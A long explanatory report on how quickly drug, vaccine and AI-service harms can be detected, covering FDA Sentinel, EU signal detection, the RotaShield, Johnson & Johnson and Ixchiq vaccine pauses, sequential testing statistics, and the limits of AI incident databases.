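These contributions do not show that the FDA acted sooner than it would have without Sentinel. The Sentinel Initiative's *Sentinel ICPE 2017 Symposium Snapshot of the First Year Integrating Sentinel* (2017) reports total times of 277, 302, 336 and 741 days for four early questions. In one analysis, planning took 192 days and computation took 31, so faster computers would have saved little time. Norén and colleagues cite a survey in which half of the responding drug companies said they needed such analyses within two weeks.

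Some safety questions remain unresolved for years. In 2019, data from a pregnancy registry suggested that modafinil and armodafinil, which are used for narcolepsy, might cause heart defects in babies. Sentinel analyses in 2019 and 2020 found no link with heart defects, and a further analysis found no link with other malformations. The FDA was still reviewing that last result when the Sentinel Operations Center published its assessment in September 2025.

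The FDA also has to wait until enough people take a new drug. Between 2022 and 2024, the agency used Sentinel for monitoring it had planned at approval for 12 drugs. For seven of them, it was still checking whether the drug had enough users for a study.

Many harms are hard to study in claims data. *Six Years of the US Food and Drug Administration's Postmarket Active Risk Identification* (2023) reports 133 safety concerns that the FDA evaluated with Sentinel from 2016 to 2021, and 197 decisions that the system was inadequate for the question. Sentinel was most often adequate for blood clots, which claims record reliably. The most common reason for rejecting it was that the question concerned harm to a foetus, so Sentinel would probably have been little help with valproate.

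The FDA now also screens Sentinel for harms nobody has suspected. By December 2025 it had done this for eight products. Two of the searches produced alerts that staff investigated as possible new signals, and staff closed both investigations at the first stage.

### Europe's safety committee and the company pilot

PRAC began work in July 2012, with a mandate that covers everything from detecting a harm to communicating it. In the committee's first six years, EU regulators reviewed more than 26,000 potential signals, validated 563 and confirmed 465, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. EMA said this showed that the regulatory network could reliably detect, assess and manage signals.

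The counts measure how much work the regulators did, not how fast. Measuring the committee's effect on speed would require the dates of first reports, signals and decisions from before and after 2012. PRAC's deadlines at least make it harder for a validated signal to go unanswered, as the French safety unit's request about benfluorex did in 1999.

The EU also tried having companies search EudraVigilance for signals about their own products. The law originally required this for every medicine. EMA's *Update on the pilot of signal detection in EudraVigilance by marketing authorisation holders* warned that this could duplicate work and overwhelm the agencies with notifications, so the EU began with a pilot in February 2018. The pilot covered about 300 substances, according to Citeline's *EU Safety Signal Detection Pilot Extended Again*.

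Companies had sent 61 separate notifications by December 2025, fewer than expected. Regulators judged 13 of them valid and confirmed one, which PRAC assessed in 2023. EMA's own staff reviewed more than 61 potential signals in an average month of 2025.

The pilot probably yielded little because companies and regulators were searching the same reports. Companies may also have dealt with some signals by applying for a label change, or have been reluctant to raise problems with their own products. The EU ended the pilot in 2025 and dropped the duty to send separate notifications. Companies must still monitor the database, but they now report what they find through label changes and periodic safety reports, as EMA's *Questions and Answers on Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2026) explains.

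On 11 March 2026, the FDA made its adverse event reports easier for outsiders to search by opening a public dashboard with near-real-time data. *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring System* (Lakhan, 2026) describes more than 32 million reports from the dashboard. Outsiders might now spot some signals sooner, but it is too early to tell.

### Three vaccines

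Regulators have sometimes paused a vaccine within weeks or months of the first harm. All three cases below led to a pause, so they show how quickly regulators can act but not how quickly they usually do.

| | RotaShield | Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine | Ixchiq |
|---|---|---|---|
| US approval or authorisation | 31 August 1998 | 27 February 2021 | 9 November 2023 |
| First US pause | Mid-July 1999 | 13 April 2021 | 9 May 2025, for people aged 60 and over |
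| Time from approval to pause | 10½ months | 6½ weeks | 18 months |
| End of the pause | Never resumed | 23 April 2021 | 6 August 2025 |
| Final outcome | Manufacturer withdrew it in October 1999 | FDA restricted it in May 2022 | FDA suspended the licence on 22 August 2025 |

#### RotaShield

The RotaShield vaccine protected infants against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. In trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 others developed intussusception, a blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into the next. Chance could explain the difference, but the package insert listed the condition as a possible reaction, and the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which advises the government on vaccines, recommended watching for it.

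By 7 July 1999 the national reporting system for vaccines had received 15 reports of intussusception after rotavirus vaccination. In *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (1999), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) calculated how many cases to expect by chance in the week after a dose. Before the vaccine, New York hospitals had admitted 51 of every 100,000 infants a year with the condition. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses by June, and the weeks following those doses added up to about 28,800 years of infant life. At the New York rate, about 15 cases would occur in that time. Among infants vaccinated by June, only 11 cases had been reported within a week of a dose.

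So there were fewer reports than expected by chance, and a rule that compared only reports with expected cases would not have led to a pause. But CDC staff knew that doctors fail to report many cases, and they had early results from two studies that looked for cases in hospitals. In Minnesota and at Kaiser Permanente, a health insurer and hospital group in California, the rate in the week after vaccination was about 300 per 100,000 infant-years, roughly six times the New York rate. This evidence was thin, since the Minnesota rate was based on three cases and the Kaiser rate on one.

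The CDC wrote that the data "suggest but do not establish" a causal link, and recommended postponing vaccination until November. The earliest of the reported cases had begun on 21 November 1998, less than eight months before this recommendation. That interval includes the delays in reporting, assessment and response. On 22 October 1999 ACIP voted to stop recommending the vaccine, according to the CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*.

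#### The Johnson & Johnson vaccine

On 13 April 2021 the FDA and CDC recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. After more than 6.8 million doses, six women aged 18 to 48 had developed clots in the veins that drain the brain, together with low platelet counts, and one had died. Very roughly 10 people in a million have a clot in these veins each year, so two or three cases might have occurred by chance in the two weeks after vaccination. But clots together with low platelets are extremely rare, and European regulators had just linked the combination to AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses similar technology.

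ACIP met the next day, and again on 23 April. By then doctors and officials had found 15 cases, all in women, among about 8 million doses. CDC analysts estimated that a million doses given to women under 50 would cause about 7 cases and prevent 6 deaths from COVID-19. In women aged 50 and over, the same number of doses would cause about 1 case and prevent nearly 400 deaths. The committee voted 10 to 4 to resume vaccination of all adults with a warning, and the agencies lifted the pause that day.

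The ten-day pause also gave the agencies time to warn doctors against heparin, the usual treatment for clots, which could have made these patients worse. As more cases appeared, the FDA restricted the vaccine in May 2022 to adults who could not or would not take another COVID-19 vaccine.

#### Ixchiq

Ixchiq contains a live, weakened chikungunya virus, and trials had shown that it could cause a chikungunya-like illness. The first American report of a serious adverse event arrived on 26 June 2024 and concerned an 83-year-old man who developed a fever and confusion-like brain symptoms three days after vaccination. Five more arrived by the end of December. CDC staff presented the six cases to ACIP on 16 April 2025.

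Meanwhile, the French island of La Réunion was using the vaccine during an outbreak, and serious reactions occurred there too, mostly in older people. EMA restricted the vaccine to people under 65 on 7 May, and the FDA and CDC recommended their pause two days later, more than ten months after the first American report. If we take the April presentation as the date of recognition, the assessment delay was almost ten months and the response delay was 23 days.

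EMA announced in July that it would lift its age restriction. On 6 August the FDA ended the American pause and approved stronger warnings, but 16 days later it suspended the licence. Prasad, the head of its vaccines centre, cited four new serious reports, one about a 55-year-old man with symptoms of meningitis or encephalitis. The four reports brought the total of serious cases from 28 to 32, and those in people under 65 from 6 to 7.

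This small change in the evidence can hardly explain the large change in policy. Prasad also stressed that no trial had shown that the vaccine prevents the disease, since the FDA had approved it on the basis of antibody levels. But this was already true on 6 August, when the centre had a different acting director. According to the FDA, the licence was voluntarily revoked in January 2026.

### What the vaccines had that most drugs lack

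People get a vaccine on a known day, and the manufacturer can estimate how many doses doctors have given, so officials can count cases of a suspected side effect in the following week and compare them with the number expected by chance. When the FDA asked the maker of the vaccine Ixchiq for such figures on 15 August 2025, the agency had them in time for its decision a week later. But a patient may take an arthritis drug for years, with gaps, so it is much harder to say which heart attacks happened "on the drug".

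Calculating the expected number also requires a background rate. CDC staff could calculate one for RotaShield from seven years of New York hospital records. Norén and colleagues point out that background rates can differ substantially between databases. If CDC staff had used a rate half as high, the expected number would have been about 7, and the 11 reports would have looked alarming.

Listing a harm in advance helps in two ways. Doctors who have read about a possible reaction are more likely to suspect the product, which may be why Hashiguchi and colleagues found shorter reporting delays for reactions already on a drug's label. Researchers can also prepare their studies before the first case, and the Kaiser study of RotaShield was already under way when the reports came in. Preparation worked well even for some COVID-19 vaccine harms that first came to light through individual reports.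 After doctors in Israel and the United States reported heart inflammation in young men, researchers quickly measured the risk with analyses they had already planned.

Vaccines also have a standing committee that can meet at short notice. ACIP met the day after the Johnson & Johnson pause began, whereas the FDA's advisers met about two months after the 2007 meta-analysis of rosiglitazone. The law is also more flexible for vaccines, because the head of the FDA's vaccines centre can suspend a licence without involving the Secretary of Health and Human Services. Prasad suspended Ixchiq's licence the day after the FDA asked the company to voluntarily stop distributing the vaccine.

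#### Pauses and triggers

Officials need less evidence to justify a pause than a withdrawal because they can lift a pause. The CDC paused RotaShield while saying openly that it had not established a causal link. The French committee felt that withdrawing an authorisation meant going back on its word, so it might have found a three-month pause for benfluorex easier to accept.

Pausing a drug can interrupt patients' treatment, which would be dangerous with valproate, whereas pausing a vaccine affects only people who have not yet had the dose. Regulators can avoid interrupting treatment by restricting new prescriptions and letting existing patients continue. The EMA did roughly that in 2019 with alemtuzumab, a multiple sclerosis drug, while it reviewed reports of serious side effects.

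Regulators could also agree before launch on what evidence would trigger a pause. For Ixchiq, the trigger might have been three serious reports of brain or nerve problems in people over 65. The third such report arrived on 29 October 2024, more than six months before the pause. This example relies on hindsight, though, and a rule set in 2023 might have named a different symptom or required ten cases. None of the three pauses seems to have followed a numerical trigger, so we can't judge from them how well one would work.

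### What pauses cost

The CDC paused RotaShield four to six months before the rotavirus season in most of the United States, so the pause itself caused little loss of protection. The permanent withdrawal that followed caused a much greater loss, because the next rotavirus vaccine did not reach the US market until 2006. Rotavirus was putting about 50,000 American children in hospital each year. Later estimates put RotaShield's risk of intussusception at about 1 per 10,000 vaccinated infants, or roughly 400 cases a year if every American infant had received the vaccine.

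In poor countries the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks by even more. Rotavirus killed an estimated 600,000 children a year worldwide, or about 1 in every 200 born. Even if every case of intussusception had been fatal, the vaccine would have prevented more deaths than it caused by stopping as few as 3% of rotavirus deaths. American officials were deciding for American infants, few of whom died of rotavirus, but other governments found it hard to adopt a vaccine that the United States had rejected.

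The harm done by the Johnson & Johnson pause is harder to measure. Daily COVID-19 vaccinations in the United States peaked at about the time it began and then fell. Critics blamed the pause for damaging public confidence, but many of the people keenest to get vaccinated had already done so, and demand might have fallen anyway. Americans could also get two other COVID-19 vaccines during those ten days, so the pause did much less harm than it would have done in a country with only one.

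Whether stopping Ixchiq did more good than harm depends on how often the vaccine causes serious reactions. For people under 65 making a six-month trip to an outbreak like La Réunion's, FDA analysts estimated that 100,000 doses would prevent 41 hospital stays and cause 485 serious adverse events. For older travelers, they estimated that the same number of doses would prevent 220 hospital stays and cause 250 serious adverse events. On these figures, the vaccine would do more harm than good in both groups.

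But the reports in Prasad's memo work out at about 21 serious events per 100,000 doses in people under 65 and 136 in those 65 and over. At these rates, the vaccine would prevent more hospital stays than it caused serious events in both groups on a six-month trip, though not on a four-week one. People do not report every reaction, so the true rates are probably higher. But the analysts' figures would require about 95% of serious events to go unreported in younger people and only about 46% in older people, and it is hard to see why the gap would be so large. The analysts also assumed that the vaccine prevents 97% of disease, which favoured the vaccine.

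Publicity about a pause also prompts extra reports, as it did with rofecoxib, so a rise in reports afterwards is weak evidence that the harm is becoming more common.

The table shows which delay each arrangement could shorten and how good the evidence is that it does. It also includes EMA's priority list and more complete reports.

| Arrangement | Delay it targets | Evidence that it shortens the delay |
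|---|---|---|
| FDA power to order label changes and studies | Mainly response | Suggestive: one before-and-after study with a wide confidence interval, and one quick label change |
| Sentinel studies of known signals | Response | Weak: they inform decisions, but early ones took 9 to 24 months |
| Sentinel screening for unsuspected harms | Assessment | None so far: staff closed both alerts they investigated |
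| PRAC and its deadlines | Response | Weak: no comparison of dates before and after 2012 |
| Company screening of EudraVigilance | Assessment | Points to little benefit: one confirmed signal in almost eight years |
| EMA's list of priority events | Assessment | No difference found, in a comparison that was not a good test |
| More complete reports | Assessment | Strong association, but the cause is unclear |
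| Harms listed in advance | Reporting and assessment | Moderate: faster reports of listed drug reactions, and the RotaShield case |
| Known doses and background rates | Assessment | Moderate: decisive in some vaccine cases, with no controlled comparison |
| Standing committee and reversible pause | Response | Moderate: action within days or weeks, in cases chosen because a pause occurred |
| Trigger agreed before launch | Assessment and response | Untested in these cases |

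## How fast detection can be in principle: the statistics of speed and false alarms

A trigger agreed before launch needs a number, such as three serious reports in six months. The right number depends on how many people use the product and how often the same harm happens without it. Statisticians can calculate how soon an alarm could come for a given tolerance of false alarms. For a product with a billion users, it can come within minutes.

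### Adding up the evidence

Suppose staff check a product's harm count every week with an ordinary statistical test. The test limits the risk of a false alarm only if they use it once. Each extra check adds to that risk, and if they keep checking, the test will eventually flag even a harmless product. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, report that developers at Netflix repeatedly ran such tests in the hope of catching faults early.

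A sequential test allows for repeated checks by keeping a running total of the evidence. Let μ be the number of cases expected by chance so far, and c the number that have occurred. If the product multiplies the background rate by R, the log-likelihood ratio is

c ln R − (R − 1)μ

The test keeps a running total that compares how probable the observed number of cases would be if the product caused harm with how probable it would be if the product were harmless. To test for a doubling of the rate (R = 2), each observed case adds ln 2, or about 0.69, and each case expected by chance subtracts 1. The total tends to fall if the product is harmless and to rise if it doubles the rate. The test raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

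The acceptable false-alarm rate determines that threshold. Across harmless products, the likelihood ratio (before taking the logarithm) averages 1, so at most one in 1,000 of them can ever reach a ratio of 1,000, however often staff check. A threshold of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, therefore keeps the false-alarm risk at or below 0.1%.

The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US network that links the vaccination and medical records of about nine million people, has run such tests routinely since 2005. At first its researchers had to choose R in advance. Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, recalls that they reached opposite conclusions about the same vaccine depending on whether they tested for a 20% increase or a doubling. This can happen because, with R = 2, the total in the formula rises only if the true rate is more than 1.44 times the background rate, so a real 20% increase counts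 as evidence of safety.

The network's solution was the maximized sequential probability ratio test, or maxSPRT, which uses whichever R fits the data best. When there are more cases than expected, that value is c/μ, so the total becomes c ln(c/μ) − (c − μ). Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, calculated exact thresholds for this test. If monitoring stops once 20 cases would be expected by chance, a threshold of 3.63 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%. When one case is expected, four cases give a total of 2.55 and five give 4.05, so the fifth case sets off the alarm.

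### A drug and a mass-use service

Suppose a product doubles the rate of a harm from 10 to 20 cases per million user-weeks, where one user-week is one person using the product for a week. The evidence then grows on average by 20 ln 2 − 10, or about 3.9 units, per million user-weeks, so reaching the threshold of 6.9 takes about 1.8 million user-weeks.

A drug with 50,000 users takes 36 weeks to accumulate that much use, while an AI service with a billion weekly users takes about 18 minutes. Both figures are averages, and chance could halve them or, less often, double them.

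In both cases the alarm comes after about 36 cases, of which the product caused about 18. Greater scale therefore shortens the time to detection without reducing the number of people harmed before it. It also makes a slow response much more harmful. After the alarm, the drug harms one more person every two weeks on average, while the service harms another 10,000 people a week.

The same calculation works for any stream of data. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains that the shortest possible average delay is roughly the threshold divided by the evidence in each observation. It applies this to detecting when a language model starts making things up. Each token (a word or part of a word) carries about 3.5 units of evidence, so an ideal detector would need 1.3 tokens, though real detectors are slower. In our example, each user-week carries about four millionths of a unit,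 which is why the number of users matters so much.

Small increases in risk take far longer to detect. If the product raised the rate by 10% instead of doubling it, a test designed for a 10% increase would take about a day for the service, with its billion users. It would take 55 years for the drug, with its 50,000 users, which is too long to be of practical use to a regulator.

These times assume that every case reaches whoever is counting. If only 1% do, the alarm still needs about 36 reports, which now represent 3,600 cases. Detection would then take about 69 years for the drug and 30 hours for the service.

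### Harms that are hidden or late

Software companies come closest to this ideal speed when their own systems record the fault. In a method called canary testing, Netflix gives a new version of its app to a random group of users while a similar group keeps the old one. Lindon and colleagues detected one faulty version, which made videos slower to start, in about 65 seconds. They detected another, which stopped videos from playing on some devices, in 11 seconds. The company's earlier method would have needed at least 30 minutes.

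A chatbot company can see what a user types but usually not what happens to that person afterwards. It can count worrying conversations instead, but the count depends on how it defines and finds them. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) repeats OpenAI's warning that when events are this rare, small differences in measurement can significantly change the numbers.

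If software that looks for our 10-in-a-million harm wrongly flags 0.01% of users each week, it produces 100 false flags per million users, ten times the number of real cases. An update that raised the false-flag rate from 0.010% to 0.011% would add as many flags as a doubling of the harm.

Human reviewers can check the flags, but they can't read everything. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tested supplementing a limited number of human judgments with a second model's. In one experiment, a question-answering model's error rate passed the allowed limit at step 280. Human labels alone raised an alarm at step 530, and the combined method raised one at about step 500, so adding the second model removed only about 30 of the 250 steps of delay.

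Some harms also take time to appear. If a harm follows three months after use, the service will need three months and 18 minutes to detect it, and adding users will not shorten the three months. Records can be late too. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025) reports that some Vaccine Safety Datalink studies waited 12 weeks for their data to become reasonably complete. None of the 18 recent studies it reviews that used this kind of rapid monitoring covers a medicine other than a vaccine. It suggests this is partly because harms such as kidney damage or cancer may take years to appear.

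Analysts who don't wait risk using records that later change. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* (Silva and Maro, 2026) gives an example that compares the four weeks after a vaccination with the following eight. If all four recorded cases fall in the first period, the probability of that by chance is 1.2%. If a corrected date then moves one case to the second period, the probability of a result at least that extreme rises to 11%. Silva and Maro propose planning for a limited number of such corrections in advance.

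### A wrong background rate

The worked example also assumes that we know the background rate exactly. Suppose the company thinks the harm normally occurs 10 times per million user-weeks, but the true figure is 20. A harmless service would then produce 20 cases per million, and the alarm would sound after the same 18 minutes. Collecting more data would not correct the error and would only make the company more confident that the service was causing harm.

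Publicity that raised the share of cases reported from 1% to 2% would also set off an alarm about a harmless service after about 30 hours.

Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, measured how often such errors cause false alarms. They chose 93 conditions, such as a bruised toe, that they believed the 2009 swine flu vaccine could not cause, so any alarm would be false. They then compared the rates of these conditions after vaccination with rates from the previous year.

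| Method | Harmless conditions that set off an alarm |
|---|---|
| No correction | 28.0% |
| maxSPRT | 18.3% |
| maxSPRT with calibration | 5.4% |

The target false-alarm rate was 5%. MaxSPRT corrected for repeated checking but not for the wrong background rates. Calibration used the errors on the harmless conditions to adjust the threshold, but in simulations with this kind of error it often made the test miss more real harms. Comparing vaccinated people with themselves at other times kept the false-alarm rate to 4.3% without any correction.

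*Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2021) found even higher false-alarm rates in four large American databases. Comparisons with past rates wrongly flagged between 20% and 100% of conditions that the vaccines don't cause, depending on the vaccine, the database and the adjustments. Of the 13 analyses that adjusted only for age and sex, 12 still wrongly flagged at least 40% of these conditions.

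Changes in record-keeping can reverse a result. When researchers at the Vaccine Safety Datalink tested their method on old data, a newer whooping cough vaccine seemed to cause more seizures than the one it replaced. Davis explains that recorded seizure rates had been rising, probably because the health plans had become better at collecting data. Once the researchers corrected for this, the newer vaccine had the lower risk. Similarly, an AI company that gets better at detecting dangerous conversations could wrongly conclude that its newest model has more of them than the model it replaced.

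Random assignment solves much of this problem, because the group on the old version provides a background rate for the same hours and kinds of users. Suppose the AI company gave the new version to 1% of its billion users and compared them with another 1% on the old version. It would need about 4 million user-weeks on each version, because it would also have to estimate the background rate. The alarm would come after about three days, but each further week's delay in responding would harm about 100 people instead of 10,000.

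A canary test shows only whether the new version is worse than the old one. If both versions cause the same harm, the two groups will look alike.

Another option, which Silva and Maro's method allows, is to raise the alarm only when the rate exceeds the background by a set margin. With a margin of 50%, false evidence of harm would not steadily accumulate if the background estimate were up to a third too low, but the test would also miss real increases of up to 50%. With a billion users, the smallest harm the company can detect therefore depends mainly on how accurately it knows the background rate.

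### Updates and thousands of possible harms

A drug stays the same for years, but an AI company may change its model every few weeks. A simple running total works badly if a harm starts partway through monitoring. Suppose our service is safe for a year and then an update doubles the harm. The total has been falling all year, so it would take about 41 weeks just to climb back to zero. The usual remedy is the CUSUM, or cumulative sum, which resets the total to zero whenever it falls below zero. An alarm could then follow the update within about 18 minutes.

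Even an early alarm may not identify the cause. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a system's behaviour can drift because of changes in users' prompts, the model, the tools or the refusal policy. Late harms are especially hard to trace. If a company replaces its model every six weeks, a harm that takes three months to appear will emerge two versions later, among people who have used several versions.

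A company that monitored 10,000 harms at once, with a 0.1% risk of a false alarm for each, should expect up to ten false alarms. It could keep the overall risk at 0.1% by raising each threshold from ln 1,000 to ln 10,000,000, which is an increase from only 6.9 to 16.1. The delay for the service would then increase from 18 minutes to 42.

According to *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019), raising the CUSUM's threshold lengthens the detection delay roughly in proportion, but the guaranteed average time to a false alarm grows exponentially. Large services can therefore avoid most chance alarms with little added delay. A higher threshold would not prevent the false alarms caused by wrong background rates. If the company had set 5% of its 10,000 rates at half their true value, it would still get about 500 false alarms within the hour.

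The table shows how each assumption changes the average time to an alarm. Unless stated otherwise, the product doubles the harm and the company knows the background rate exactly.

| Situation | Drug with 50,000 users | Service with 1 billion weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| Every case counted at once | 36 weeks | 18 minutes |
| Product raises the rate by only 10% | 55 years | 1 day |
| 1% of cases reported | 69 years | 30 hours |
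| 10,000 harms monitored | 83 weeks | 42 minutes |
| Harm appears three months after use | 49 weeks | 3 months |
| Harmless product, background rate set at half its true value | False alarm after 36 weeks | False alarm after 18 minutes |

Having many users largely solves the problem of too few cases, even when people report only a small share of them or the company monitors many harms. It does not make delayed harms appear sooner, reveal outcomes that nobody records, or correct a wrong background rate.

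### Choosing the threshold

The best threshold depends on how likely the harm was to begin with and how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose one product in 100 causes the harm, and a needless pause is a tenth as bad as leaving a harmful product in use. A pause is then worthwhile once the likelihood ratio reaches about 10. Now suppose patients have no good alternative, so a needless permanent withdrawal is ten times as bad as leaving a harmful product in use. If so, the ratio should reach about 1,000 before the product is withdrawn.

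| Action | Likelihood ratio needed | Time for the drug | Time for the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 10 | 12 weeks | 6 minutes |
| Permanent withdrawal | 1,000 | 36 weeks | 18 minutes |

With the lower threshold, up to one harmless product in ten would set off an alarm at some point. This may be acceptable for the drug, where action could come 24 weeks sooner. The service would gain only 12 minutes, so a company that sees every case immediately has little reason to accept so many false alarms. The choice is harder when few cases are reported, because the lower threshold would then save the service about 20 hours.

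A more severe harm justifies a lower threshold for raising an alarm, since leaving the product in use does more damage. Kulldorff and Silva point out that speed matters more after launch than in a trial, because a delay after launch affects everyone who uses the product instead of a few participants. They also found that requiring at least three cases of the harm before any alarm allowed a lower threshold later on without more false alarms. In a typical example where the product doubled the risk, this cut the average time to an alarm by about 5% and slightly raised the chance of detecting the harm.

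Very early alarms can mislead for reasons other than chance. Gandhi and colleagues describe an apparent fivefold increase in Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, soon after the launch of the shingles vaccine Shingrix. The increase shrank as monitoring continued. They suggest that people who get a vaccine early tend to be at higher risk of the harms being monitored.

False alarms do less harm if the first response is only to investigate. Yih, Fireman and colleagues (2011), in *Active surveillance for adverse events*, report that the Vaccine Safety Datalink produced ten signals in three years of monitoring five vaccines. Internal investigation showed that nine were spurious, and the tenth eventually led to a change in national vaccination policy. If officials had suspended a vaccine after each signal, they would have been wrong nine times out of ten. Because they investigated first, the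 false alarms mainly took up staff time.

An AI company can also match its response to the strength of the evidence. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* suggests options including an audit, human review, a fallback and suspending a single feature. Very weak evidence could be enough for an audit, while suspending a feature that many people depend on would need stronger evidence.

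A rollback is easy to reverse, but it can still do harm if the earlier version was worse in other ways. Mengesha and colleagues estimate from OpenAI's figures that ChatGPT's default model gave the desired response in about 40% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm in early 2025, and about 92% at the end of the year. If OpenAI had responded to a new fault in December by restoring the January model, it would have brought back many undesired responses.

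## What AI incident databases can and cannot detect

Harms have to be recorded before anyone can raise an alarm about them. Two of the best-known public records of harm from AI are the AI Incident Database, which belongs to the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Both get most of their cases from the news.

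### How the databases collect cases

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database. Human editors check whether it describes a harm or near harm in which an AI system allegedly played a part, and group reports of the same event under one numbered entry. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the database had received 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, mostly news articles, and 123 named contributors had sent 84% of them. Most of these contributors submit articles they happen to read rather than searching for cases.

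By mid-November 2026, the highest entry number on the front page of the AI Incident Database was 1828. The database is growing faster than it used to. *AI Incident Roundup* reported 101 new entries for August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025) and 148 for May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026). Editors added about 210 more in the following three and a half months.

Atherton, who edits the database, warns against treating these numbers as a measure of harm. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Reports of fake election videos there had led Atherton to search back through the local press. Also, 47 of the first 122 entries in that batch describe events from before 2026. One concerns Google's earthquake alert system, which reportedly failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people in Turkey in February 2023, more than three years before the entry.

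The OECD's monitor relies on software instead of volunteers. A news service groups more than 150,000 articles a day by event and passes on the groups that involve AI. Language models then label each event as an incident (actual harm), a hazard (harm that could plausibly follow) or neither. They also label each article, and if those labels differ from the event's, the monitor uses the most common one. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the software collects articles for only four days after an event, and that later ones are likely to become a separate entry. The monitor may therefore count a crash and the lawsuit that follows a year later as two incidents.

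The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in spring 2026. By 12 November the total had risen by 30% to about 18,935. More than a third of the spring entries were hazards, in which no harm had yet occurred. Recent examples include a pledge by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down AI development for safety. Around the middle of September, though, the total fell from about 17,600 to about 17,000, perhaps because someone had removed duplicates.

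### Why a rising count is hard to interpret

The number of recorded incidents depends on how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and what share of the harms reaches the database. Suppose that use triples, harm per use halves, and the share of harms recorded doubles. The database would then contain three times as many incidents, even though each use has become half as dangerous.

AI incident databases probably record only a small share of cases for most harms. Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to notice the harm, connect it with AI, keep a record and tell someone else. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit its definition of an incident. If half of the remaining cases passed each step, fewer than 2% would be recorded. A shocking answer from an American chatbot has a good chance of being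 recorded, but a credit-scoring system that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English has very little chance.

Journalists and researchers still use the databases to describe trends. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses language models to classify entries in the AI Incident Database. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the 2026 World Disasters Report and *Time* magazine have used trends from the tracker. In February 2026, Atherton wrote in an informal blog post that "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model", and four days later a *Guardian* headline called the post a study.

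The OECD points out that AI incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This comparison corrects for journalists' growing interest in AI, but not for how much people use AI. A wave of articles about new products would lower the share even if AI were causing more harm. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, divides the entries into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage, so a theme's share can fall because another theme is getting more attention.

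### Self-driving cars: the news and the official record

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads to report collisions within ten days and the number of miles driven each year. These reports are a better record than a news-based database and can be used to check one. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares them with the AI Incident Database.

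One study found 75 incidents involving self-driving cars between July 2014 and February 2025, with 565 news reports. The mean delay from event to report was 170 days. The curve the study fitted to the delays implies a median of only about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports must account for most of the mean. Some of the late reports may be follow-up articles, since the average incident has seven or eight reports. If so, the first news came sooner than the mean suggests. Deepfake incidents after 2021 reached the news faster, with a median delay of one day and a mean of 17 days.

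From January 2019 to February 2025, the database recorded at most four self-driving incidents in any month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions. The two monthly counts were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). Shifting one series by up to six months raised the correlation to 0.20 at most, which could still be chance, so late reporting is not the main reason the counts differ.

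Despite the low correlation, the incident database could contain the worst crashes. California's reports include minor collisions that few newspapers would cover, and the database could omit most of these without missing a serious crash. But it failed to show a large drop in risk. In October 2023 a robotaxi from the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet, and Cruise suspended its operations. Its collisions in the California record fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but its count in the incident database rose slightly because the suspension drew so much press coverage.

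#### The six phases of a harm

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments had to choose measures before they had reliable case counts, and many based their choices on which phase they judged the outbreak to be in. Abraham and colleagues propose six phases for harms from AI, each calling for a different response, from watching for early cases to audits and mandatory reporting. They used statistical rules to assign each month of the self-driving record to a phase.

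| Phase | Meaning | Months in this phase |
|---|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No known cases, perhaps because nobody has looked | 73 |
| Rare occurrence | Scattered cases at a very low rate | 0 |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Cases grow faster than use | 16 |
| Endemic, unmitigated | A steady, high rate that safeguards have not reduced | 13 |
| Endemic, mitigated | Cases continue, but less often and less severely | 26 |
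| Rare, mitigated | Few and mild cases because controls work | 0 |

The rules did not work well. When Abraham and colleagues applied them to both records, the phases matched in only 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Moving one cutoff slightly also switches 26 of the 128 months between "mitigated" and "unmitigated", which would call for quite different responses.

Incident counts alone also cannot be used to distinguish changes in the cars' safety from changes in how much they were driven. The number of incidents stayed flat from the end of 2020 to November 2024, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. This would happen if the cars were getting safer while driving more, but the fall could also be due to chance.

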